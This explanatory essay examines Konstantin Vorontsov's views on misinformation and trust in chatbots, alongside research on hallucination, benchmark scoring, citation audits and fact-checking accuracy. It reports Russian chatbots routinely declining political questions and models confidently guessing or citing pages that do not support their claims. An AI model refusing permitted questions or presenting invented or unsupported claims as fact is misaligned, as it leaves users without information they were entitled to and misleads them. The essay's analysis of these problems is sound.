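# Konstantin Vorontsov on trusting and checking the output of generative AI

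## Who Vorontsov is and how he came to the question of trust

Konstantin Vyacheslavovich Vorontsov is a Russian computer scientist who works on machine learning and the statistical analysis of text. He teaches at Moscow State University and holds the honorary title of Professor of the Russian Academy of Sciences. (The Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov is a different man.) In public statements since 2021, he has warned that computers can produce convincing falsehoods faster than people can refute them, and that readers trust fluent programs more than they should. He wants such programs to quote, check facts and assess how reliable a source is.

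These programs are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write by choosing one next word, or piece of a word, at a time. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Hallucination is the usual word for a false statement that such a model presents as fact. Verifiability means that a reader can check an answer's claims against something other than the model. If an answer about a law gives the clause's number and exact words, a reader can look it up. A paraphrase with no reference gives the reader nothing to look up, even if it is correct.

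### From topic models to contested news

Vorontsov graduated from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1994, took a first doctorate in 1999 and gained the higher Russian degree of Doctor of Science in 2010. His personal web page, *Konstantin Vorontsov*, also credits him with more than 115 papers and with supervising 17 doctoral theses. He has taught machine learning at the Yandex School of Data Analysis, whose undated profile of him, also titled *Konstantin Vorontsov*, names him as the creator of MachineLearning.ru, a Russian-language site on the subject.

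One of his research subjects is topic modelling, a statistical method for finding which topics each document in a collection belongs to and which words make up each topic. Vorontsov (2017), in *Многокритериальный тематический анализ текстовых коллекций* ("Multi-criteria topic analysis of text collections"), described the task as a matrix factorisation. The model approximates a large table of how often each word occurs in each document by the product of two smaller tables, one of words by topics and one of topics by documents. Many pairs of tables fit equally well, so researchers add further criteria, known as regularisers, to favour some solutions over others, for instance those that arrange the topics in a hierarchy.

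A topic model does not detect whether texts are true, or even whether they disagree. It will put two articles about Ukraine under one heading although they contradict each other. In 2020 Vorontsov published a paper with D. G. Feldman and T. R. Sadekova that tried to capture the difference, and he later explained the approach to the Academy using two texts about the same event. The words "Russia", "Ukraine" and "Poroshenko" (Ukraine's president from 2014 to 2019) occur equally often in both, so the texts can be separated only by grammar and tone. Poroshenko is the subject in the first text and the object in the second, while Russia performs the action in the first and is only a location in the second. The negative words go with Russia and the Kremlin in one text and with Kiev and Ukraine in the other. The paper's model therefore treats an opinion as a stable combination of words, their roles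 in sentences and the feeling they carry. This is enough to detect that two accounts conflict, but not to determine which is right, which cannot be done by counting within the two texts.

Vorontsov told the science news site Scientific Russia that he was setting up a laboratory for this line of work at Moscow State University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It would develop technology to detect fakes, manipulative language, the polarisation of opinion and the emotional effect of texts. He thought two research communities were not working together. By his account, the number of papers on detecting fake news grew fifty-fold in a couple of years from 2016, while the humanities went on studying information warfare at their old pace and with very little data. By August 2024 he headed a Laboratory of Machine Learning and Semantic Analysis at the same institute, according to the list of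 posts at the start of his talk *О преподавании искусственного интеллекта и машинного обучения* ("On teaching artificial intelligence and machine learning") (Vorontsov, 2024). This may well be the laboratory from the interview, though neither source confirms it. He also headed the university's Department of Mathematical Methods of Forecasting and two departments at his old institute.

### The irrefutable lie

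On 23 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences (its governing body) met to discuss artificial intelligence and information security. In his talk, *Технологии искусственного интеллекта и безопасность информационного пространства* ("Artificial intelligence technologies and the security of the information space"), Vorontsov (2021) discussed post-truth, a condition in which emotion and belief shape public opinion more than facts do. He said that a lie that people keep repeating finds supporters even after it is exposed. He also said that information technology had got out of control and so created the conditions for post-truth, which he described as an instrument of "soft power" in hybrid wars.

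The interview with Scientific Russia is undated, but its first question refers to that remark about control, so it took place after the Presidium meeting. Nobody in it mentions ChatGPT, which would be odd in a conversation about machine-made fakes after the end of 2022. It probably took place within a year of the meeting.

In it, Vorontsov explains the phrase "irrefutable lie". Anyone can now publish to millions, as only media professionals once could, and hardly anyone takes responsibility for accuracy. Unlike the truth, a lie comes in many versions. A search turns up the truth and the lies together, along with their rebuttals and the rebuttals of those rebuttals, and any of them can sound convincing. Disproved versions do not disappear. People also prefer the version that comforts them and settle into what he calls information bubbles. His example is the belief that the American moon landings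 were a hoax. He cites a poll by the Russian Public Opinion Research Center in which about half of Russians accepted it, and says the story has been refuted hundreds of times. He thinks it survives because Russians like to picture their geopolitical rival as weak and deceitful.

"Irrefutable" describes the audience here, since the moon hoax is easy to refute but people go on believing it anyway. The poll supports this less firmly than Vorontsov supposes, because it measures how many people hold the belief, not how many of them have seen a rebuttal. If most haven't, the problem is that corrections don't reach them, and a tool that puts the correction next to the claim has a fair chance of helping. The same tool will do much less if they have read the rebuttal and dismissed it. Vorontsov's own remedies therefore depend on many readers not having seen the rebuttal.

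In Vorontsov's account, neural networks (the family of programs that includes language models) multiply the amount of fake news. After training on billions of news items, he says, they can generate something that resembles news, and ordinary people will take it for real, although it comes from "a machine that does not know anything about the outside world". He puts the possible output at millions of fake items a minute, without giving a source, and compares them with the decoys that accompany a missile to confuse air defences. The comparison is slightly inexact, because air defences have to deal with everything on the radar screen, whereas fake news misleads people only if they read it. Its effect therefore depends on how much of it reaches people through the search engines, social networks and recommendation systems that Vorontsov also lists among the causes.

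He nevertheless does not blame the technology. "People create threats to each other," he says, and he compares information technology to an axe, which can be used to build a house or, as in the famous novel, to kill an old woman. On this view, lying is an old social habit that machines have made easy. He says that developers have to choose between what he calls the light side and the dark side, and that he will never work on technology that generates fakes.

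That division of blame suits a propagandist who orders a thousand false stories, but it suits hallucination rather badly. Someone who asks a chatbot an honest question and gets an invented answer hasn't misused it, and the developer didn't set out to deceive anyone. A general-purpose language model fits neither side of Vorontsov's choice, because the same program writes both honest and false summaries. In late 2021 he was dealing with people who use machines to lie, and he designed his scheme of protection around that problem.

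### Three levels of protection

Vorontsov told Scientific Russia that there is a shield for every sword. Spam led to anti-spam filters and viruses to antivirus software, he argued, so software against fakes and propaganda would follow. He had been just as confident when he spoke to the Presidium, where he surveyed methods from fact-checking to scoring a source's credibility and concluded that current technology could handle the job. He wants the countermeasures to work at three levels.

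The first is the state, which in his view needs a large-scale system for monitoring information. Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, already looks for and blocks websites with illegal material on terrorism, extremism, drugs and dozens of other matters. Vorontsov is also concerned with fakes and what he calls ideological and information warfare, which the law does not cover and whose danger is harder to estimate.

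The second level consists of public organisations and professional communities, mostly journalists and volunteers, who fact-check claims by comparing them with evidence and judging whether they are true. They need special search systems to keep up, and he counted more than a hundred such platforms launched around the world in recent years.

The third level is the individual reader. Vorontsov expected browser extensions that would mark passages containing fakes or manipulative techniques, show alternative opinions and link to evidence or refutations. The software would warn readers but leave the text readable, because he says that forbidding people to read it would be impossible "and even inappropriate". He does recommend information hygiene, the habits that protect a reader from false or manipulative material, such as asking where a claim comes from and who gains from it. But he calls telling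 people to think for themselves "empty words", because nine people in ten believe they are cleverer than average and each is sure they already think critically. He would rather have schools teach critical thinking and software prompt people as they read.

The first level is open to the objection that a state able to label falsehoods could also label dissent as false. This objection is hard to dismiss in Russia, which in March 2022 made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about its armed forces and whose courts have since jailed critics of the war in Ukraine under that law. In an opinion piece, *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race*, Dubow (2023) argues that leaders in Moscow have long seen control of the information space as a way to secure their hold on power, and that they redoubled their efforts after the "colour revolutions" in neighbouring countries.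 Language models provide indirect evidence as well. The Moscow Times (2025) reported a study from Ghent University in Belgium that compared 14 leading models, including Chinese ones, and found the most political censorship in two Russian products, YandexGPT and GigaChat. Both routinely avoided politically sensitive questions, often by replying that they could not discuss the topic or by sending the user elsewhere. The study does not show whether an official demanded this or the companies judged it prudent, but the effect on a reader who wants to check a political claim is much the same.

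The second level is not independent of the first either. Nazarenko's lecture at Vorontsov's university, *Искусственный интеллект в эпоху постправды* ("Artificial intelligence in the post-truth era"), presents the Russian fact-checking project lapsha.media. Its staff get some of their leads from executive authorities and verify some claims with the authorities' help. This is sensible for a rumour about a burst water main, but when a claim is about the authorities themselves, it means relying on the accused party as a source, possibly the only one.

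Vorontsov saw the difficulty. "We cannot ban everything," he told Scientific Russia. He said security has to be balanced with freedom of speech, and that nobody can find that balance without a public consensus, meaning an explicit or implicit agreement between the authorities and civil society. He is right in principle, and he concedes that the regulator should not draw the line alone. The problem is that he allows the agreement to be implicit. Where people risk prison for contradicting the official account, their silence looks like agreement, so a government could claim a consensus it never had.

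A second difficulty is deciding what the monitoring should look for. Vorontsov told the Presidium that fakes were neither the only nor the strongest tool of post-truth, and he wanted programs to detect half-truths, omissions, "ideologemes" and attacks on a society's "sociocultural code" too. Evidence can settle whether a quotation is genuine for people of any politics, but someone has to decide which ideology counts as an attack. In the interview he separates constructive ideas from destructive ones. He thinks China is fortunate to have judged Mao's decisions 70 per cent correct and 30 per cent mistaken, because a people can look ahead more easily with such a belief, though he himself calls the ratio "all made up". A fact-checker would have to mark it as unsupported. Here protecting a society's confidence conflicts with telling it the truth, and Vorontsov does not say which should take priority.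 This problem affects his third level least, provided that readers can choose whose warnings to install.

### From fakes to chatbots

Vorontsov's remarks on language models come from *Why Russia's Approach to Artificial Intelligence May Save Civilization*, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik International published on 22 April 2024. The national pride in the headline is Sputnik's. The quotations are probably about a year older than the article. In one, Vorontsov treats OpenAI's GPT-4 as a recent breakthrough and says that researchers reported glimpses of general artificial intelligence in it "in late March". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft researchers posted a paper making that claim later that month. The article mentions later events, including a study of August 2023 and a speech Vladimir Putin gave that November, but only in the journalist's narration. So Vorontsov's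 list of what language models cannot do most likely describes the models of spring 2023. His talk of August 2024 is later but deals with teaching, and none of these statements covers the models of 2025 and 2026.

In the earlier interview, Vorontsov feared that fakes would drown a drop of truth in an ocean of lies. In the Sputnik International article, he attributes the same fear to developers at Google, but he now describes a different source of falsehoods. He says that the model, when generating text, "can distort and mix facts in bizarre ways", and this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Readers who follow his information hygiene can then still ask where a claim comes from, but asking who gains from it no longer helps.

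## Why fluent answers are believed when they are false

Vorontsov never set out his case step by step, but his remarks to Sputnik International amount to an argument with five premises:

1. A chatbot decides nothing except which word comes next.
2. The text it learned from mixes truth with falsehood, and it can scramble the facts further.
3. Because its prose makes sense, readers credit it with knowledge and even a character.
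4. They then hand it responsibility and stop checking.
5. Its errors therefore reach as many people as use it.

Vorontsov concludes that a chatbot needs to be able to quote and to check facts. The claim that "some people" hand over responsibility appears only in the journalist's narration, not in Vorontsov's own words.

### Choosing words and thinking

The article quotes Vorontsov as saying that "the chatbot does make decisions except for what word to generate next" (a "not" is evidently missing after "does") and that it "cannot 'think'". But he also says that GPT-4 was "already close to" being intelligent and had acquired abilities nobody had taught it. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because GPT-4 also generates text word by word. If that ruled out thinking, GPT-4 could hardly have been close to intelligent.

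Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that human speakers also produce one word at a time. One can describe any process that produces text, including a person dictating a letter, as a series of choices of the next word given the words so far. This description leaves open how much goes into each choice. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, uses very little, only the two preceding words. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those words are "out of". The model therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and it errs at least half the time.

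Modern models also differ. In ten trials, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1. It produced both the steps and the answer by choosing one word at a time.

Komashko (2024), a lawyer at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, makes the same inference as Vorontsov in *ChatGPT, Text, Information*. She calls ChatGPT a better version of T9, the predictive text on mobile phones, and argues that a program that strings words together cannot analyse anything. When the Russian chatbot GigaChat passed a medical examination in early 2024, she concluded that the examination tested memory.

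That reply does not work for a problem whose solution nobody knew. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof could not have come from memory, and a proof is a chain of reasoning. If "think" means having experiences or intentions, the proof doesn't settle whether the models think. But thinking in that sense has little bearing on whether to trust an answer, since people trust pocket calculators, which have neither experiences nor intentions.

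So the fact that a model predicts words does not show that it cannot reason. Vorontsov's argument needs only the weaker claim that a fluent answer is not necessarily true, and that claim holds. A word can be likely because it is true, because many people have repeated it, or only because it fits the sentence, and the text reads the same in each case.

### Where the false statements come from

Some hallucinations do come from errors in the training text, as Vorontsov supposes. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out", and add that later stages of training reduce some of these hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But their main result is that a model will produce false statements even if its training text contains no errors.

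In the first stage of training, a model learns the statistics of a huge body of text. Models seldom make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such patterns. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

The proof treats the model as a judge of statements. Any statement to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold counts as valid, and the rest count as errors. A model that makes a poor judge must also be a poor source:

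err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of false statements in what the model generates, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of verdicts the judge gets wrong on an even mix of true and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible false ones, and δ measures the gap between the model's probabilities and real frequencies, which is usually small after this stage. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the judge can do no better than chance, so err_iiv is about a half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny and the error rate comes out close to 1, as one would expect from guessing among 365 dates.

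A related result covers facts that do appear in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage of training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

Even so, hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training could teach a language model to decline in the same way, and Kalai and colleagues blame the standard tests for how much models still guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores none, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so declining is better. In general,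 when an error loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing is better only if the chance of being right is greater than t. That threshold is 50 per cent for a one-point penalty and 90 per cent for a nine-point penalty. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent of the questions right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 52 per cent. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

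Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, and it is convenient for a developer to blame guessing on leaderboards that the whole industry uses. But the company's own comparison suggests that a developer can sharply reduce guessing without waiting for those leaderboards to change.

### How often models guess in 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing by asking models questions about business, law, health, science and other fields, which they answer without documents or search tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, score a wrong guess lower than no answer, much as Kalai and colleagues had recommended.

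The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of plainly wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer, rather than the share of all its answers that are false.

In autumn 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's models had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since dropped questions that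 had become too easy, so the later 59 per cent does not show that OpenAI's models got worse.

GPT-6.2 Astra guesses this often even though only Claude Fable 5.2 gets more of the questions right. An invented example shows how a model can get more questions right and still give a higher share of false answers. Out of 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 24 wrong and declines to answer 16. Model B gets 50 right and 5 wrong and declines to answer 45. So 24 of A's 84 answers are false (29 per cent), compared with 5 of B's 55 (9 per cent).

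The published results include a similar pair, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis also gives each model a net score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, which is 48 for Opus 5.5 and 54 for Carbon. Combined with the models' hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus 5.5 got about 65 questions right and 17 wrong, while Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, roughly 21 per cent of Opus 5.5's answers were false, against 7 per cent of Carbon's. The firm picks questions that are hard for the best models and allows no searching, so the share of false answers is probably lower in everyday use.

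### Whether readers notice

Vorontsov says people think a chatbot "is smart and knows a lot", and that this is untrue. His point about knowledge is now outdated, since Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 per cent of those hard questions right without looking anything up. Readers who assume such a model knows the answer are often correct, but two experiments published in 2025 suggest that many trust it just as much when its answer is false.

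In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right, then compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence. People who saw the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

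*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance, which is closer to what Vorontsov fears than the belief measured in that experiment. In the study, 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources.

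This evidence supports the claim about fluency rather well, but it supports the claim about responsibility only in part, because the participants had little to lose by being wrong. Someone filing a tax return may take more care.

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Training can therefore reward the same confident style that misleads readers.

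Komashko doubts that the prose is so seductive. In 2024 she found Russian texts by neural networks bland and thought it immediately obvious that no person had written them. But someone who has just typed a question into a chatbot already knows that a machine wrote the answer, as did the people in both experiments. Her own examples include both careless and careful use. One website published a long article about plans for the Balashikha metro and its preparations for the football World Cup. Balashikha, a town near Moscow, has no metro and has never hosted a World Cup. A researcher who asked ChatGPT for references, however, looked them up and found that all of them were fake, including the authors.

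Better models may make the problem worse in one respect. Someone who checks a model that is wrong a quarter of the time soon finds a mistake and keeps checking. With a model that is wrong once in two hundred answers, checking will seem a waste of time long before they find an error. Stopping is then reasonable for most questions, but the remaining errors go unnoticed.

### Whether the errors spread

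Vorontsov argues that if millions of people use a chatbot, "misconceptions can become widespread", which he calls an "anti-civilization phenomenon". Komashko considers it a myth that chatbots can do "irreparable damage to human civilization" through misinformation. She is responding to similar fears from others, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but her argument also applies to Vorontsov.

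She argues from history that misinformation comes from the nature of human society and that AI has only made people notice it. Journalists invented stories long before AI, and one of those stories held a Pulitzer Prize for a while. She quotes an 1898 book on the systematic bribery of the French press in the mid-nineteenth century. In May 2023 Chinese police detained a man on suspicion of spreading false news that he had made with ChatGPT. Some headlines announced that China had arrested someone for using ChatGPT, a distortion that did not require AI.

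Vorontsov could accept nearly all of this, since he also regards lying as an old habit. He told Scientific Russia that he worries about its new scale and speed. Komashko shows that the cause is old, but the harm could still grow when falsehoods become much easier to produce. She also describes how models deteriorate when they learn from machine-made text, and such training can pass one model's falsehoods on to another.

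A different weakness in his premise is that a misconception becomes widespread only if many people receive the same one. Three people who asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday could have received three different false dates, and few people would ask. Errors that a model copies from its training text are more likely to repeat from one user to the next, but later training removes some of these. Invented facts therefore tend to do scattered damage, which can ruin a court filing or a patient's treatment without giving a whole society the same misconception.

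Komashko has the stronger argument about the word "irreparable". Under Vorontsov's own "law of the preservation of civilization", the probability that a civilisation destroys itself is proportional to the product of the energy it generates, its stock of existentially dangerous technologies, and the number of people who will do anything for power. Misinformation could affect that probability only by increasing one of these quantities, for instance by winning followers for such people, and Vorontsov does not argue that chatbot errors do this.

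### When trust is reasonable

Vorontsov's premises imply that a reader needs some reason to believe a chatbot's answer other than the quality of its prose. They do not imply that such an answer is never worth believing.

One reason is that models are more reliable on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Large models seldom err on Einstein's birthday, as Kalai and colleagues note, but according to *PhantomBench* (2026), the rarer a concept is in the training text, the likelier a model is to invent facts about it. This is a problem in medicine and law, which are full of rare terms and where people consult a model because they lack the expertise to spot a mistake. Models can also get easy questions wrong. Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia (2024), in *The Evaluation of GenAI Capabilities to Implement Professional Tasks*, found that GPT-4 and GigaChat Pro had error rates of up to 50 per cent on the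 basics of law, economics and education, and they describe the errors as accidents unrelated to the difficulty of the question. Those models are long out of date, but a model may still get an easy question wrong when it concerns an obscure person.

A model's record of declining to answer is another reason to believe the answers it does give, and readers can use the scoring rule as well as testers. If acting on a false answer would do nine times as much harm as acting on a true one would do good, a reader should be more than 90 per cent sure before acting. Model B just passes, since 91 per cent of its answers are true. Model A, at 71 per cent, falls well short, though it is accurate enough when less is at stake, as in a pub quiz. Truth hardly matters in a birthday toast, as Komashko says of congratulatory speeches in general. The dose of a medicine calls for far more than 90 per cent certainty,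 and the reader has to check the dose itself, because even with a good average the reader cannot tell which answers are false.

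## Quotation, sources and fact-checking as conditions of trust

Few readers will check every answer, so Vorontsov wants the program to do much of the checking. He told Sputnik International that a model should quote, check facts, judge how reliable its sources are and recognise fakes and deception. He said researchers had worked on these tasks for years, and it seemed inevitable to him that developers would combine the researchers' methods with language models. In his view, the models he was describing, probably those of spring 2023, could not quote verbatim, link to primary sources or assess them.

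### One claim and five checks

In his 2021 talk to the Presidium, Vorontsov presented the methods as separate research tasks, but a fact-checking program can run several of them in sequence. Suppose a chatbot writes that Northbridge, an imaginary town, closed its only hospital in 2024.

The program first sorts sentences into three groups: those that make no factual claim ("Northbridge is charming"), those that make an unimportant one, and those that make one worth checking, such as the sentence about the hospital.

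Next it looks for evidence. Vorontsov did not list this as a separate task, though every later step depends on it. According to HSE University's *AI Assists with Fact-Checking*, a program from the university is likely to answer "insufficient information" when Wikipedia doesn't mention a fact, and Wikipedia may well have nothing on a small town's hospital.

A wider search might find four pages. In stance detection, a program decides whether each page agrees with the claim, disagrees with it, discusses it without taking a side, or is unrelated. A blog post agrees that the hospital closed. A town council notice disagrees, because it announces the closure of only the maternity ward. A newspaper article discusses a trade union's fear that the whole hospital will close. The last page is unrelated, because it is about a different Northbridge.

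The program then estimates how credible each source is. Vorontsov listed signs such as how much unreliable material the source has spread before, how likely it is to be a bot, its style and the education of its readers. The council should score higher than the blog. Finally, the program gives a verdict on a five-point scale from true to false. "Mostly false" fits here, since the town did lose part of its hospital.

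A mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong. If a program got each of the five steps right 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right only 59 per cent of the time.

Programs that detect deception analyze the wording of a text rather than outside evidence. Vorontsov's clues to deception include needless repetition, impersonal verbs, pressure on the reader and a lack of detail about times and places. Much of this research is about people who lie. The clues probably help little with hallucinations, because a model can supply an invented date as easily as a real one.

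The scores Vorontsov reported in 2021 are now out of date, but they show how uneven the field was. Deception detection scored 70 to 92 per cent, depending on the task. Stance detection reached 97 per cent on news but 68 per cent on Twitter, and estimates of source credibility reached 81 per cent accuracy. He gave no score for the verdict itself.

The two figures for stance also use different measures. The 68 per cent is accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. The 97 per cent is an F1 score, which combines the share of a program's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The two measures can give very different results. For clickbait, headlines that misrepresent their articles, he reported accuracy of up to 86 per cent but an F1 score of at most 68 per cent.

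### Why most warnings can be wrong

Vorontsov concluded that these tasks were "quite solvable" with existing methods. Whether they are depends partly on how common false claims are. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a checker that is right 90 per cent of the time on both true and false claims catches 45 of the false ones but also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 true ones. Only 45 of its 140 warnings, or 32 per cent, are correct.

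If half of the 1,000 claims were false, the same checker would give 450 correct warnings and 50 wrong ones, so 90 per cent of its warnings would be correct. A test with many false claims therefore makes a checker look better than it will in ordinary reading. For 90 per cent of its warnings to be correct when only 50 claims are false, the checker could wrongly flag just 5 of the 950 true ones, so it would have to be right about true claims 99.5 per cent of the time.

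Real checkers in 2026 fell well short of that. In *Does the Citation Matter*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used a program called HallOumi to decide whether web pages supported the statements that cited them. They compared it on 100 statements with human coders, who judged 33 of them unsupported. HallOumi caught 30 of the 33 but also flagged 16 statements that the coders accepted, so about a third of its 46 warnings were false alarms. If only 50 in 1,000 statements were unsupported and the error rates stayed the same, about one warning in six would be correct.

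A checker for AI-written legal answers did better in *GANDR* (2026). Two annotators with legal training agreed with about 80 per cent of its warnings, and it caught 88 per cent of the claims they questioned. It would probably catch a smaller share in ordinary use, because the researchers drew equal numbers of claims from each of the tool's four verdicts, three of which are warnings. Only a quarter of the sample was therefore claims that the tool had passed, where any problems it missed would be found.

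Even a checker whose warnings are correct only 32 per cent of the time would be useful to a professional fact-checker, who could read the 140 flagged claims instead of all 1,000 and find 45 of the 50 false ones. But a reader whose browser marks 95 true statements as doubtful will probably switch the extension off or begin to doubt things that are true. Vorontsov's optimism was therefore more justified for the journalists and volunteers at his second level of protection than for individual readers.

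A second checker could help. If its errors were independent of the first one's, running it on the 140 flagged claims would leave about 40 correct warnings and 10 wrong ones. But two language models reading the same page may well misread it in the same way.

### Links, support and truth

Retrieval has removed much of the technical obstacle that Vorontsov described. A program turns the user's question into a web search, fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. The model writes its answer with that text available and attaches links. It can copy a sentence instead of reconstructing it from training, and an ordinary program can confirm the quotation by searching the page for the exact text.

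*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) found that as early as October 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the search chatbot Perplexity usually gave sources, so the complaint about links was out of date when Sputnik International printed it in April 2024.

A link is useful only if the page exists, supports the claim and is accurate. Missing pages are the easiest problem to fix. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the links had apparently never worked, since the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of them. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, confirmed dead links fell below 1 per cent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same tool but kept proposing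 addresses that the tool had flagged.

Models often cite relevant pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the facts. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining many pages.

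The method may be somewhat harsh, because it treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for all the unlinked sentences before it, including any that the model had not taken from that page. The models date from before the summer of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, produced very different figures. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split answers to popular searches from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims. The cited pages conflicted with 4 per cent of the claims and, as far as the researchers' program could read them, did not address another 7 per cent. Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September. After correcting for HallOumi's mistakes, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 57 per cent of the statements that cited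 them. One summary advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

The gap shows that no single citation error rate applies to the whole product. It does not show that the summaries got worse between spring and autumn, because the health questions were harder and the two teams used different checkers. An unsupported link may also do more harm than no link. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted answers with citations more, and findings that Google's users rarely check a summary against its sources.

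A checker can also match a number to the wrong entry in the source data. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) deals with papers that AI agents write from experimental results, where the same value may appear for different quantities among thousands of entries. Finding the number in the results proves little until the checker knows which entry the paper's sentence refers to.

Even a page that supports a claim may be wrong. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a study in which 71 to 86 per cent of assistants' sources were found credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In another study, a detector labelled about 16 per cent of the pages it examined as AI-written. If a chatbot repeats a made-up claim from such a page, the reader still gets a working link to the source.

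This is why Vorontsov wants models to judge their sources, but credibility scores are a crude measure. Agnoli and colleagues scored pages on features such as authors' credentials, dates and disclosure of funding. These scores had almost no relation to how well the summaries met criteria doctors had written.

Summaries did not score better on the doctors' criteria when their sources supported more of their statements, and those with no sources did about as well. This does not show that support is unimportant, because omissions accounted for 89 per cent of the accuracy points that the summaries lost. A summary can accurately report every page it cites and still omit a symptom that should send a patient to hospital.

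### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a much stronger kind of check. OpenAI's models found their proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, no matter how fluent the proof is or how often the model hallucinates.

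The reader then has to trust only the checker and the translation of the theorem into Lean. An expert still needs to review the translation. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something its author did not intend, and the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Claims about hospitals and medicines have no equivalent mechanical check, because no fixed rules lead from a set of web pages to the truth about Northbridge. The closest substitute is checking that a quotation exactly matches its source, which is just as mechanical but shows only that the source contains those words.

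### Showing all sides

Vorontsov told Sputnik International that a chatbot discussing a social conflict should present the "reasonable positions of all parties", because otherwise it will make the conflict worse. He also wants models to identify polarised opinions and perhaps help break up information bubbles.

He cited a study, without naming it, in which ChatGPT had the political views of an average software engineer from the San Francisco Bay Area, typically liberal and environmentalist. *ChatGPT justifies liberal leanings with its own values, researcher reports* (2023) describes a similar case, in which ChatGPT presented its human alter ego as Maya, a 35-year-old software engineer with liberal views. Nothing confirms that Vorontsov meant this research.

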